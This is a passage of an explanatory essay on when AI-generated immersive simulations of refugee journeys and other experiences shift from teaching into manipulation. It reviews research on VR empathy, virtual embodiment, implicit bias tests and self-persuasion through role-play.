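# When immersive AI-generated simulations cross from education into manipulation

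## What is an immersive AI simulation, and why might one be manipulative?

An immersive simulation is an experience, in text, sound, image or virtual reality, in which a person takes part in events instead of hearing about them. Classroom role-plays, flight simulators and disaster drills are older examples. AI systems can now write the scenes, voice the characters and draw the surroundings, so one person with a written description can produce what used to take a team of specialists. People want such experiences for training and for fun, and some want them to change what somebody believes. Trying to change beliefs this way can be good teaching, but it can also be manipulation, meaning, for now, influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

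Suppose a teacher is about to teach a class of sixteen-year-olds about migration. She asks an AI system for a first-person simulation of a family fleeing a war. Each student will play the eldest child, who helps decide what to pack, which driver to trust and whether to wait for an uncle who has stopped answering his phone. The teacher wants the students to learn how such journeys go. She also writes in her request that she hopes the simulation will change how they see refugees.

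A class at United Nations University has already built something close to this to teach people about atrocities in Sudan. Its AI character, Amina, plays a woman in a refugee camp in Chad. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a reporter asks Amina how she came to the camp, and the character answers aloud, in the first person, that she fled her home town in June 2023 and that the journey was terrifying. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) presents Amina alongside a second character, a fictional commander of the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan. A language model generates both characters' answers, drawing on cultural and contextual material that other AI agents have collected. In the teacher's simulation, students would go through an escape themselves instead of hearing a character describe one.

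### The forms, and what a prompt now produces

The simplest form is role-play by text, in which a general-purpose chatbot plays the border guard or the smuggler and the student types replies. Interactive fiction, a story that changes with what the reader chooses or types, adds a plot with consequences. If the family sells the car in one scene, it has no car in the next.

For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a text system in which participants co-write a story about their own lives with language models. The participant first fills in a form about their circumstances. One model then writes how an event might begin for that person, another forecasts how it would affect them, and a third combines the two into a plot. The participant writes the story, and when they pause, another model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. In one scenario,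 the participant faces a 14-month wait for a medical appointment because of cuts to the grants that train specialists. A researcher can make a new simulation by changing a single plain-text file. The developers' sample file describes a world in which gravity stops working, and a refugee scenario would presumably take no more effort.

Voiced characters like Amina are the next step up, followed by generated video and worlds that a person can explore. The software behind explorable worlds is usually a "world model", which generates a scene and predicts how it will change as the user moves or acts. Google announced its newest world model, Genie 4, on 28 October 2026, at first for selected testers only (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). On 18 November, Google opened it to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

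A Genie 4 user creates a world from a text description or an image, then types further instructions while inside it, for instance to add a character or change the weather. The worlds have sound, and characters can speak to the user. Google suggests "interactive learning" as one future application. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, lists several limits that would matter to a teacher. A session lasts about a minute, and visual details drift during that time. The model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, so a student exploring a named Sudanese town would see a partly invented version of it.

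Runway, a company known for video generation, showed a rival system as a research preview in September. In Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), the user types actions, including speech, for any character or for the scene itself, and sessions have no preset length. In one demonstration, a player crosses a desert as a survivor while a second person, the "director", turns the sunset into a starry night and makes the campfire flare. In the refugee lesson, the teacher could act as the director, and her students might not know that anyone was changing the scene.

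Generated worlds vary a good deal in how long they stay consistent. Ant Group, Westlake University and Zhejiang University demonstrated a car race that ran for 30 minutes without a cut or a reset, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026). In their approach, ordinary program code keeps track of the objects and the rules, and a generative model produces the images. 机器之心 also found that Genie 4 falls somewhat short of expectations in actual use. A race track is much easier to keep consistent than a family in a crowded bus station.

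Other systems build lasting places that people can visit afterwards. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) describes a tool, publicly available since November 2025, that makes 3D worlds from text, images, video or a rough layout. Users can edit, combine and export these worlds. The firm's *Announcing the World API* (2026) describes a programming interface that lets other companies generate such worlds on demand inside their own products. According to *Atlas* (2026), World Labs' newer model makes 360-degree panoramas from text, and turns still images into up to a minute of video along a camera path that the user sets. For *Lyra 2.0*, a project of the chip company NVIDIA, Shen, Bahmani and colleagues (2026) published the code and trained model for generating explorable 3D scenes, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately.

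Headset virtual reality is the most enveloping form. The headset fills the field of view and follows the movements of the head, which tends to produce presence, the feeling of being in the simulated place while knowing one is not. If participants also have a virtual body that moves with their own, they may feel embodiment, the sense that this body is theirs. Until recently such experiences were slow to build, because specialists had to model the shape, surface and behaviour of every object by hand and produce convincing sound and images. *Building Simulations with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Grierson, 2024) describes a hypothetical resident of a small Australian town who watches a simulated bushfire destroy her own home, then takes off the headset in the community hall. The paper suggests that generative AI might make this scenario practical "in the next decade". Two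 years later, much of the scene-building already takes only a prompt.

Conversation was the other bottleneck because characters in headsets mostly followed scripts or served a single purpose, as Bozkir and Kasneci (2025) explain in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, but language models have now made open-ended talk with them feasible. Headsets can also record eye movements and gestures, so whoever runs the software could learn where a student looked when the shelling began.

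So in December 2026 the teacher could have a long, branching text story with speaking characters, and some short scenes to walk through, ready for the next day's lesson. A continuous headset journey lasting the whole lesson would probably still need someone who can combine several tools.

Such a simulation may still be inaccurate. When McCormack and Grierson asked an image generator for people piling sandbags in a flooded town, it put the sandbags where they would have held back almost no water. When a prompt named a place, the generator tended to produce a clichéd picture of it. Current models draw far better than those of 2024, but that doesn't remove the clichés, and a sixteen-year-old who has never seen a refugee camp has little to check the picture against.

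### Who asks, who takes part, who supplies the system

The requester is the person or organisation that asks for the simulation. The participant is the person who goes through it. The provider is the company that supplies the AI system and sets its rules.

The person who requests a simulation may also be the one who takes part in it. A man who suspects that he is unfair to refugees might ask for the flight story for himself. He knows its purpose because he chose it. He can tell the system to redo a scene that seems rigged, and he can stop whenever he likes. If his views change, his position is roughly that of someone who picked up a book knowing what its author would argue.

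In the classroom, the teacher has all of that knowledge and most of that control. She chose the view of refugees she hopes the students will leave with, and they haven't read her request. They are sixteen, they have to be in the room, and she marks their work. The AI system may deal only with her while it builds the simulation. It now matters whether the students know the aim, whether they could decline, and whether they would mind if they found out later. These questions hardly came up for the man on his own.

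None of this makes the lesson wrong. Teachers often decide things for their students, and it would be hard to teach literature if every pupil had to consent to every novel. But the classroom lacks the safeguard the man had because he ordered his own simulation, so someone has to add one. It is also very easy for one person to choose a simulation that others will experience. With the As-If Machine, a researcher writes the scenario, gets a web address and sends it to the participants.

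How much the provider can do depends on how the requester gets the system. Google has tested Genie 4 for harmful output and puts a watermark in all the video and sound the model generates, though only software can detect it, not a student watching the scene. If a school buys a product that another firm built on World Labs' interface, that firm stands between World Labs and the teacher. If somebody runs Lyra 2.0 on their own machine, no provider monitors what they generate.

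The simulation is about refugees, but they have no part in the request. Albrecht says one risk of characters like Amina is that they misrepresent vulnerable populations, and recommends that the affected communities share control of such characters, with the authority to approve or change what the characters produce.

### What might change, and by how much

The teacher hopes to change her students' "view of refugees", which could mean at least three things. A belief is taking something to be true, for instance that most refugees stay in a country next to their own. An attitude is being for or against something, such as admitting more refugees. Behaviour is what a person does, such as signing a petition or sitting next to the new boy from Sudan at lunch. Any of these can change without the others. One student may learn the correct figures and stay opposed to admitting anyone. Another may become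 much more sympathetic but come away wrongly convinced that nearly all refugees cross a sea in a rubber boat. If the teacher measured only attitudes, she would count the second student as a success.

Researchers often also measure how an issue feels. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured psychological closeness, meaning how concrete and personally relevant a distant event or risk feels, separately from attitudes to policy. They also asked some participants to rate on a slider how willing they would be to oppose funding cuts, which measures stated intention rather than behaviour.

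Because each study uses its own questionnaire, researchers usually convert results into a standardised effect, often written *d*:

*d* = (average of the simulation group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose students rate their warmth towards refugees from 0 to 100, and their answers have an SD of 20. A class that had an ordinary lesson averages 50, and a class that went through the simulation averages 54. The effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, which researchers usually call small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 58% of the simulation class score above the other class's average, compared with 50% if the simulation had no effect. An effect of 0.5, usually called medium, would mean a gap of 10 points and raise that share to about 69%.

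An average shift of 4 points could mean that every student moved by 4 points, or that one in five moved by 20 and the rest didn't move. The second pattern would be more worrying if those few were the most suggestible. The measured effect also depends heavily on what the comparison group did. In one of their experiments, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the same simulation had an effect on closeness of 0.36 compared with an expert-written story on the same issue, and 0.80 compared with co-writing on an unrelated topic. The size of an effect doesn't show whether the influence was legitimate, because good teaching can have large effects and a clumsy attempt at manipulation may have none.

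### Why a simulation is hard to classify

Roughly, informing people means giving them true and relevant material and letting them draw their own conclusion. Persuading them means pressing for a particular conclusion openly enough that they can notice and push back. Manipulating them means bringing them to a conclusion by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. The teacher would be informing her class if she handed out figures on displacement. If she invited someone from a refugee charity to argue for admitting more families, the speaker would be persuading them. If she passed off an invented massacre as a real one, she would be manipulating them, even if her cause were good.

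The simulation is harder to classify, because nobody in it has to state the conclusion. If a leaflet says "border guards treat families brutally", a student can ask which guards, how often, and who counted. In the simulation, a guard shouts at her and tips her bag into the mud, and she has no stated claim to question. The scene shows one event, is openly fictional, and closely resembles events that have happened. She may still leave believing that border guards in general treat families brutally, and may feel that she worked it out for herself.

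A simulation persuades mostly through the selection of details. A person or a model decided whether the guard was brutal or bored, whether the family had a legal route it could have tried, and whether the father had fought for one of the armed groups. Each detail can be realistic while the whole set heavily favours one view. Letting participants make choices doesn't necessarily correct this, since the author also wrote the options. Absorption in the story doesn't necessarily help either. Researchers call it narrative transportation and think it leaves less attention for arguing back, and Ashkinaze and colleagues designed their system to encourage it. They also barred the software from attributing thoughts or emotions to participants. This rules out heavy-handed lines such as "you realise how wrong you were about these people", but it also removes the one place where a student could see the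 claim and reject it.

Experience can still be a good way to learn. It is hard to grasp from a table of figures how little time a fleeing family has and how bad all its options are, and a student who has felt that pressure may judge refugee policy better. Novels and films also select their events, and few people call them manipulative for that alone. But a group that wants fewer refugees admitted could use the same method, asking for a simulation of life in a small border town whose school and clinic are overwhelmed. Every event in it might be realistic. Two classes could go through the two simulations and come out with opposite attitudes, though neither could point to a false statement in what it was shown.

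## How much does virtual reality change attitudes?

Whether two classes would come out of those simulations with opposite attitudes depends on how strongly such experiences affect people. Researchers have run dozens of experiments with virtual reality headsets, quite a few of them about refugees. Just after taking off the headset, people tend to feel warmer towards the group they met in it. The effect on their behaviour looks much smaller, and few researchers have checked whether the effects last.

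### From the headset to an attitude

A headset's software redraws the scene whenever the participant moves her head. If she looks over her shoulder, she sees what is behind her in the virtual place rather than the laboratory wall. This match between moving and seeing helps produce presence. In *We Wait*, a virtual reality news experience, the participant may feel she is standing on a dark beach in Turkey, beside a family that has fled Syria and is waiting for a boat.

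Embodiment takes more equipment. *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias* (Banakou, Beacco and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The participant looks down and sees a life-sized virtual body where her own should be. Trackers on her hands, waist and feet pick up her movements, so when she lifts an arm, the virtual arm rises at the same moment. A virtual mirror shows her the body from the front. The first-person view and matching movement are enough to give most people a strong sense that the virtual body is theirs. The illusion is weaker if the body lags behind their movements or if they watch it from outside.

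The idea comes from an older experiment with a rubber hand. An experimenter hides a person's real hand, lays a rubber one on the table in a natural position, and strokes both in the same rhythm. The person may soon feel that the rubber hand is her own. The illusion can work even when the rubber hand or virtual body doesn't look like the participant's. White participants usually report about as much ownership over a Black virtual body as over a White one.

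Researchers have several ideas about how virtual reality could change attitudes. Presence might make a distant event feel close, and people may revise their views more readily about things that feel close. Embodiment might draw on people's views of themselves, which are mostly favorable. If a virtual body feels like their own, some of that goodwill may spread to the group the body seems to belong to. People also take on traits they associate with their virtual body, which psychologists call the Proteus effect. In one experiment that Banakou and colleagues recount, people negotiated more aggressively in a tall virtual body than in a short one. If embodiment does shift attitudes in these ways, it gives participants no new reason for their views that they could examine, which makes it hard to classify as teaching or manipulation.

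### The average effect

*Exploring the Impact of Immersive Media on Prosociality* (Canet and Marin-Garcia, 2025), the largest recent summary, is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 85 studies with 11,746 participants. Every study used a headset to show participants people from another group at risk of exclusion or discrimination, such as refugees or people with schizophrenia. The average effect was *g* = 0.44 for the 66 studies from earlier meta-analyses and 0.36 for the 19 newer studies (*g* is *d* with a small correction for small samples).

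The results behind these averages differ a great deal. Canet and Marin-Garcia estimate that more than four-fifths of the variation between studies reflects real differences and not chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any single simulation will do. The effect also depends on what researchers measure:

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 57 | 0.48 |
| Intention to help | 21 | 0.47 |
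| Attitudes | 45 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness to the other person | 13 | 0.27 |
| Behaviour, mostly donating money | 9 | 0.14 |

On the teacher's scale of warmth towards refugees, where the standard deviation was 20, an effect of 0.38 would be a gap of almost 8 points. About 65% of the simulation class would score above the other class's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With an effect of 0.14, the figure for behaviour, the share would be about 56%. The differences between the five outcomes are not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them. Still, the order of the effects fits a familiar pattern in psychology, where people who say they will help often don't.

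The figure for attitudes also combines two kinds of measure. Nine studies used a reaction-time test of "implicit" prejudice and found an average effect of 0.53. Six studies asked people openly about their prejudice and found an average effect of 0.30, which was not statistically significant. A teacher who wants to know what her students now think would presumably care more about their answers to direct questions.

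About half of the 85 studies tested university students aged 18 to 25, with an average effect of 0.42. Nine studies recruited members of the general public, and their average effect of 0.29 was not statistically significant. Nine studies with widely varying results are too few to show whether virtual reality changes the public's attitudes, so a campaign that hopes to persuade voters has little basis for relying on it.

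The group in the simulation seems to matter more than the age of the audience. Studies about refugees averaged 0.56. Nine studies about groups that participants may hold responsible for their own hardship (five on homelessness, three on drug or alcohol addiction, one on transgender identity) averaged only 0.09. The gap between these nine and the studies on racism, migration and refugees was statistically significant. Participants apparently bring their existing judgements into the simulation, so someone who already blames addicts for their addiction will probably not change her mind after ten minutes in a headset. This counts against the fear that an immersive simulation can give people whatever attitude its maker likes.

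The true averages may be lower than these. Canet and Marin-Garcia included only journal articles, and journals tend to publish positive results more often. They also had to combine studies that addressed different questions. Some compared a headset with a screen, some compared one virtual body with another, and some only tested people before and after.

### The headset or the story?

Suppose one class uses virtual reality headsets to watch a film about a refugee family and warms to refugees by 8 points, while another class watches the same film on the classroom screen and warms by 5. Most of the change would then come from the film, and the school could have achieved that much without paying for headsets.

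Boomgaarden, Nikolaou and Schwabe (2022), in *Changing social attitudes with Virtual Reality*, looked at 50 findings from 39 studies and concluded that virtual reality has a greater effect on social attitudes than less immersive versions. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Present, empathetic, and persuaded*, pooled 25 results on stories. More immersive versions had a strong effect on presence but only small effects on empathy and persuasion. If attitudes changed in step with presence, one would expect a larger gain in persuasion. Immersion had no significant effect on narrative transportation, though this finding rests on only four results.

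Canet and Marin-Garcia broke the comparison down further, counting every kind of helpful or sympathetic response together:

| Headset compared with | Comparisons | Advantage of the headset (*g*) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same content on an ordinary screen | 21 | 0.53 | Yes |
| A screen on which the viewer can look around the scene | 11 | 0.28 | No |
| A written version | 6 | 0.45 | No |

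The results for written versions varied so much that the average means little. Without three extreme results, the headset's advantage over text shrank to 0.30 but became statistically significant. Cheap cardboard viewers that hold a phone did not do significantly better than less immersive formats. In eight studies, researchers compared perspective-taking in virtual reality with an older method, such as asking people to imagine themselves in someone else's place. The virtual version's advantage, 0.31, was not significant.

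Giving people a virtual body doesn't seem to be essential. Boomgaarden and colleagues found that embodiment made no difference to the headset's advantage. In Canet and Marin-Garcia's data, 360-degree documentaries, in which the participant stands beside real people and listens, had an average effect of 0.53. Computer-generated experiences in which the participant plays the other person averaged 0.40, and the difference was not significant. For intentions to help, the documentaries averaged 0.72 and the first-person experiences 0.01, though these figures rest on only ten and six studies respectively. So, at least in a headset, the teacher may gain little by having each student play the eldest child, as she plans, rather than watch a good film in which a real eldest child talks.

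Most of the effect plausibly comes from the story, with the headset adding some. Canet and Marin-Garcia suggest that the emotional intensity of the content may matter more than the technology, and that an identifiable victim may be the main trigger of empathy. Headsets can also distract from the story. Newcomers may pay more attention to the device, and viewers who are free to look anywhere may be facing the wrong way when something important happens.

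### The "empathy machine"

In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Milk called virtual reality the "ultimate empathy machine". He had co-made *Clouds Over Sidra*, a 360-degree film about a refugee child, which became one of the productions researchers in this field use most. Canet and Marin-Garcia call the claim bold and unsubstantiated, and much of the research since the talk has aimed to test it.

Virtual reality's effect on empathy depends on the kind of empathy. Emotional empathy is feeling for or with another person, while cognitive empathy is working out what that person thinks and why. Martingano, Hererra and Konrath (2021) titled their meta-analysis *Virtual Reality Improves Emotional but Not Cognitive Empathy*. Canet and Marin-Garcia found the same pattern, with an average effect of 0.45 on emotional empathy and a non-significant 0.20 on cognitive empathy. For 360-degree documentaries, the cognitive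 effect was only 0.04. Yet seven studies of such films about refugee children found an average effect on empathy of 0.81, among the largest in the collection.

Two other meta-analyses concluded the opposite, that virtual reality mainly helps cognitive empathy. Canet and Marin-Garcia have reasonable objections to both. One rested on only three studies of cognitive empathy. The other relied on a questionnaire for health workers that mixes the two kinds of empathy, but counted it as purely cognitive. The dispute isn't over, since only 12 of the 85 studies measured cognitive empathy.

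This matters for the refugee lesson because the teacher wanted her students to learn how such journeys go. On this evidence, a headset film would quite reliably make them feel sorry for the child, but it might not help them understand why the family chose one driver over another. Canet and Marin-Garcia suspect that a single short session isn't enough to improve that kind of understanding. Martingano and colleagues recommend experiences that make people work at empathy.

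Critics have gone further and argued that virtual reality can work against empathy. *Disrupting the “empathy machine”* cites research in which stress and anxiety widened the gap between people's empathy for their own group and for others, so a simulation that puts someone through an extreme situation could undermine its own purpose. The paper also warns that a few minutes of simulated disability can leave people believing that a disabled person's whole life is as frustrating as those minutes were, which may lead to indirect discrimination instead of empathy. A sighted person in a blindfold learns roughly what the first hour of blindness is like, but nothing about how someone lives after twenty years of practice. Similarly, students who go through a simulation of the worst week of a refugee's life may come to picture refugees as permanently terrified and helpless.

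### Wearing another skin

The best-known claim in this field is that White people become less prejudiced after a few minutes in a Black virtual body. Most of the evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test, in which a person uses two keys to sort faces and words as fast as she can. In one round, Black faces share a key with unpleasant words and White faces share a key with pleasant ones. In another round, the pairings are reversed. If she is faster with the first pairings, the test records an implicit bias in favour of White people. Scores run from −2 to 2, with 0 meaning no bias.

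In the first experiment, Groom, Bailenson and colleagues gave participants a Black virtual body for little more than a minute, in a job interview, and implicit bias against Black people rose, according to *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias* (Hasler, Spanlang and Slater, 2017). Peck, Seinfeld and colleagues later gave White participants a fuller illusion of having a Black body, for about 12 minutes in a calmer setting, and bias fell. In *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body* (2016), Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater had White women in a Black virtual body follow a virtual Tai Chi teacher and still found less bias a week later.

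Hasler and colleagues found no such effect among 32 White women, whose implicit bias dropped by about 0.1 whether their virtual body was Black or White. They also filmed the women with a virtual partner and counted how often they copied the partner's gestures, which people tend to do without noticing when they feel rapport. The women copied their partner more when the partner's skin colour matched that of their own virtual body. This result is more interesting than another test score because hardly anyone would think of faking it, but it describes behaviour only during the simulation, not afterwards.

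Banakou, Beacco and colleagues then asked whether the mood of the scene could explain the conflicting results. They gave 92 White women either a White or a Black virtual body and had each of them wait three minutes at a busy crossroads for a virtual friend. About 80 White characters walked past. They smiled and nodded at some participants, ignored others, and stared angrily at the rest and turned away. After adjusting for an earlier test, the researchers compared each group's bias with the average of all the groups. Among women with a Black body, bias was 0.20 below that average with the friendly crowd, 0.09 below it with the indifferent crowd and 0.11 above it with the hostile one.

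These numbers are rough, because each group had only about 15 women. Women in a Black body facing the hostile crowd scored about the same as women in a White body, so it is safer to conclude that the hostility wiped out the benefit than that it made anyone more prejudiced. Banakou and colleagues think that distress stops people from forming new positive associations with the body they are in.

This should worry anyone who wants to teach about discrimination by simulating it, because the main purpose of such a scene is to show hostility. In the refugee simulation, the exercise may stop working when the guard tips the bag into the mud.

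Later studies mostly fit this account. *Exploring the Effect of Cooperation in Reducing Implicit Racial Bias* reports a larger drop in bias when participants in a Black virtual body cooperated with a Black character than when they shared a neutral scene. *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* reports a drop even in a neutral scene with no story, and suggests that stressful scenarios probably caused the earlier reversals.

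The closest thing to a replication from 2026 concerns age instead of race. In *Can avatar affective valence determine whether virtual reality embodiment reduces implicit workplace ageism?*, Elyoseph, Bodner and Friedman (2026) gave 107 Israeli men in their twenties one of four virtual bodies: Albert Einstein, the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah, an ordinary older man or an ordinary young man. Implicit bias against older people fell among the men who had been Einstein (*d* = 0.65) and fell less among those who had been the ordinary older man (*d* = 0.36). Both groups were also more willing to hire a 60-year-old applicant than men who had been in the young body. Being Nasrallah didn't raise bias against older people, although the researchers had expected it to. In exploratory analyses, it did seem to lower the men's self-esteem and strengthen their tendency to link careers with men, a subject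 the simulation wasn't designed to address.

### What the implicit test can show

These experiments found little effect on openly stated prejudice. In the study by Banakou, Beacco and colleagues, neither the virtual body nor the crowd changed the questionnaire answers, and Elyoseph and colleagues found no difference in stated ageism between their four groups. So the case for embodiment depends heavily on how much we trust the implicit test.

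One weakness of the bias test is that people get better at it with practice. For *What my bias meant for my embodiment* (2024), 158 students at the University of Florida explored a virtual building on their own computers, without a headset, believing they were trying out a tour of a new campus building. They had a White, Black or alien avatar, or none. The average bias score fell from 0.56 to 0.49, and the avatar made no difference. The most likely explanation is that the students had just taken the same test. If the researchers had given everyone a Black avatar, they might have credited it for the drop. In the crossroads experiment, too, the average across all groups fell, from 0.50 to 0.39. Simple before-and-after studies can't account for this improvement, so a comparison between groups is needed.

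The desktop result also matters because most people will encounter AI-generated simulations on a laptop or phone. The students felt only weak embodiment, and the researchers suspect that an effect on bias requires a stronger feeling. Only 54% of the students were White, however, so this was a weaker test of the original claim than one might expect from a sample of 158. Unexpectedly, students with more pro-White bias scored higher than others on parts of the embodiment questionnaire when they had the Black avatar. The researchers suggest that the avatar may have called up stereotypes, which these students then acted out.

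A person's implicit bias score may not reflect what she believes. It measures how quickly she pairs faces with words, and she may be quick because she has absorbed a stereotype that she rejects. A lower score after ten minutes in a headset may show that a new association is fresh in her mind, without any change in what she believes or would vote for. When psychologists followed up nine short interventions that had all reduced implicit bias immediately, none still worked several hours to several days later.

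On questionnaires, people can present themselves as fairer than they are. Their scores may also have little room to rise. Participants in the crossroads experiment could hardly have improved much, because they already averaged 86 beforehand on a scale where 95 is the least prejudiced answer. No good study has yet tested people who openly hold negative views.

### Meeting the other group instead

Participants can also keep their own identity and meet members of another group in virtual reality. This approach builds on the contact hypothesis, the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that contact between groups reduces prejudice when they have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of those in charge.

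Tassinari, Aulbach and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of positive and negative intergroup contact in virtual reality*, tried to meet all four conditions. In Finland, 53 participants played a ball game in a team with another real person, whose avatar was either White or Black. In Italy, 134 participants played either with or against the other player. After cooperating with a Black avatar, participants in Finland said they felt warmer towards Black people, but their implicit scores didn't improve. In Italy, only the implicit scores improved. Competing with a Black avatar didn't improve attitudes. The Finnish study had far fewer participants than the 150 the researchers had planned for, and they had to exclude nine who couldn't say what colour the other avatar's skin was.

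A larger American experiment, *Intergroup contact in virtual reality* (2026), varied the participant's virtual face, the race of the virtual people and whether the encounter was pleasant. According to the research team's summary, VICTR Lab's *Intergroup contact in VR Publication*, the 262 participants became more accepting of characters from another group when they wore a stranger's face instead of their own. Pleasant encounters also made them feel more overlap between themselves and the other person. Both results concern views of virtual characters and may not carry over to real people.

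Virtual contact can also increase prejudice or social distance, as it did in some of the 54 experiments that Tassinari and colleagues had reviewed earlier, particularly when participants took on the body of someone from the other group. Banakou, Beacco and colleagues mention a similar case in which men who learned Tai Chi in a woman's virtual body afterwards showed more implicit bias against women than men who had a man's body. The researchers attributed this to the stress of the task and its masculine image. The people who built these experiences didn't want these results and wouldn't have known about them without testing participants afterwards.

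### After the headset comes off

Almost all the results so far describe the first hour after the experience. Canet and Marin-Garcia used only measurements taken straight afterward, even where a study also had later ones, so their 0.44 doesn't measure whether the change lasts a month. The week-long effect in the Tai Chi study by Banakou and colleagues is encouraging, but it was on the implicit test, and all the participants were women.

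Cogburn, Bailenson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Racism in Immersive Virtual Reality*, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 95 White, liberal students either to experience racism as a Black man in virtual reality or to do nothing. Immediately afterwards, the virtual reality group reported greater awareness of structural inequality and more general empathy. All the students then took a 14-week anti-racism course, and by the end the groups no longer differed significantly.

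The study's design can't show whether the effect wore off. The students who used virtual reality may have kept their early gains while the course brought the others up to the same level. Or they may have lost those gains and then learned the same things from the course as everyone else. Telling these apart would have required a group of students who had the headset experience but no course. For a school, the practical answer is similar either way, because once every student had taken the course, those who had also worn the headset were not measurably ahead.

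## Does playing a part change what a person believes?

Many people in the headset experiments had little to do except look around. A role-play also requires participants to speak and make choices as somebody else. In the refugee lesson, a border guard might ask the eldest child why he should let her family through, and the student playing her would have to think of reasons. Some of those reasons may convince the student. Psychologists call it self-persuasion when people come to believe a position because they have argued or acted for it. They have studied it since the 1950s, often just by having people write an essay, give a speech or do a little acting. Self-persuasion does happen, but the larger recent studies mostly find smaller effects than the older ones did, and psychologists still disagree about the cause.

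### Speeches, and a diagnosis of cancer

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King had students argue for assigned positions. The students who argued tended to change their opinions more than students who only listened.

In 1965, Janis and Leon Mann asked smokers to play a patient who learns that she has lung cancer, while other smokers listened to a recording. The method became known as emotional role-play, because participants act out a frightening event instead of arguing a case. Afterwards, the role-players smoked 10.5 fewer cigarettes a day on average, and the listeners 4.8 fewer. A follow-up in 1968 again found larger changes in the role-players. But in three studies from 1969, covering 54 smokers, role-players and listeners did not differ.

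With so few smokers, the 1969 studies could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the original result is weaker than it looks. Schwartz, in *A Critical Review and Evaluation of Smoking Control Methods*, left it out of a list of 62 studies because Janis and Mann hadn't reported how many people quit. That omission matters because smokers who only cut down often relapse. Schwartz cites a finding that half of them did so within three months, compared with 9% of those who had stopped completely. The listeners' drop was also nearly half as large as the role-players', so a good part of the change may not have come from acting.

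### Why it might work

Suppose the student at the border tells the guard that her little brother needs a doctor. She came up with this reason herself, so she probably chose one that makes sense to her, and she may trust it more than if she had read it in a leaflet. *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) lists both ideas among the possible explanations for the effect of role-play. If they are right, inventing arguments should persuade people more than reading out a script. A part that involves no arguing should persuade them very little, so the cancer role-play is hard to explain this way.

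Another possible explanation is a biased search for reasons. While the student tries to get past the guard, she looks only for reasons to admit her family. Later she judges the issue by the reasons she remembers, without allowing for how one-sided her search was. If this is right, people whose reasons are most one-sided should change their beliefs the most, and hearing the other side's arguments should undo some of the change.

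The most famous explanation is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts or actions conflict, and change one of them to relieve the discomfort. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, people paid one dollar later rated the task 1.8 points higher than a comparison group did, while those paid twenty dollars rated it only 0.4 points higher. According to the theory, twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, so the people who got it had little discomfort to relieve.

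Dissonance theory therefore predicts the largest change when people feel that they acted freely and for little reward. The other two explanations give free choice no special role. Sarup (1981) points out in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* that the theories also disagree about how an issue's importance affects the advantage of role-play over listening. If dissonance theory is right about choice, students in a compulsory lesson should be fairly safe from self-persuasion, because each of them can think, "I only said it because I had to."

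### The dissonance replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that prediction with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment in which Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had students write in favour of banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had only ten students in each group and found a very large effect size of 2.40.

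In the new study, most laboratories told students that a university committee was considering a large increase in tuition fees. The researchers then randomly divided the students into three groups:

- Students in the free-choice group wrote arguments for the increase after an experimenter had reminded them that this was voluntary and asked for their agreement.
- Students in the instructed group wrote the same kind of arguments, but the experimenter simply told them to begin.
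- Students in the neutral group, who also had a free choice, suggested other topics for future committees.

Everyone had up to five minutes to write. Then they rated their agreement with the policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

Choice made no detectable difference. The free-choice group averaged 2.60 and the instructed group 2.66, a standardised effect of −0.03. Students in the free-choice group did feel freer to refuse, rating their freedom at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 in the instructed group.

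In the one result that did survive, students who had written in favour of the increase were less opposed to it afterwards than students who had written about something else. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, one of the lead researchers, argues that this tends to support the core of dissonance theory. But it would be expected under the other explanations too, since only these students had spent five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees. They also still firmly opposed the policy on average, scoring 2.6 on a nine-point scale.

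Defenders of the theory replied that the instructed group had felt too free. If these students also experienced dissonance, comparing them with the free-choice group would show nothing. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues answered in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, and the researchers had still reported support for the theory. Another team of critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer while writing for the increase changed their attitudes more. That correlation has other possible explanations. For example, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel pressured by the task and also be unlikely to change her mind.

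Sleegers and colleagues tested only one of dissonance theory's standard procedures, so they don't claim to have disproved the theory. But the older evidence from that procedure is limited. Of the about one hundred earlier experiments they list, all but four had fewer than 35 people per group on average. A school would be unwise to assume that students are protected from a change in belief because they have to take part.

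### Debaters who came to believe their side

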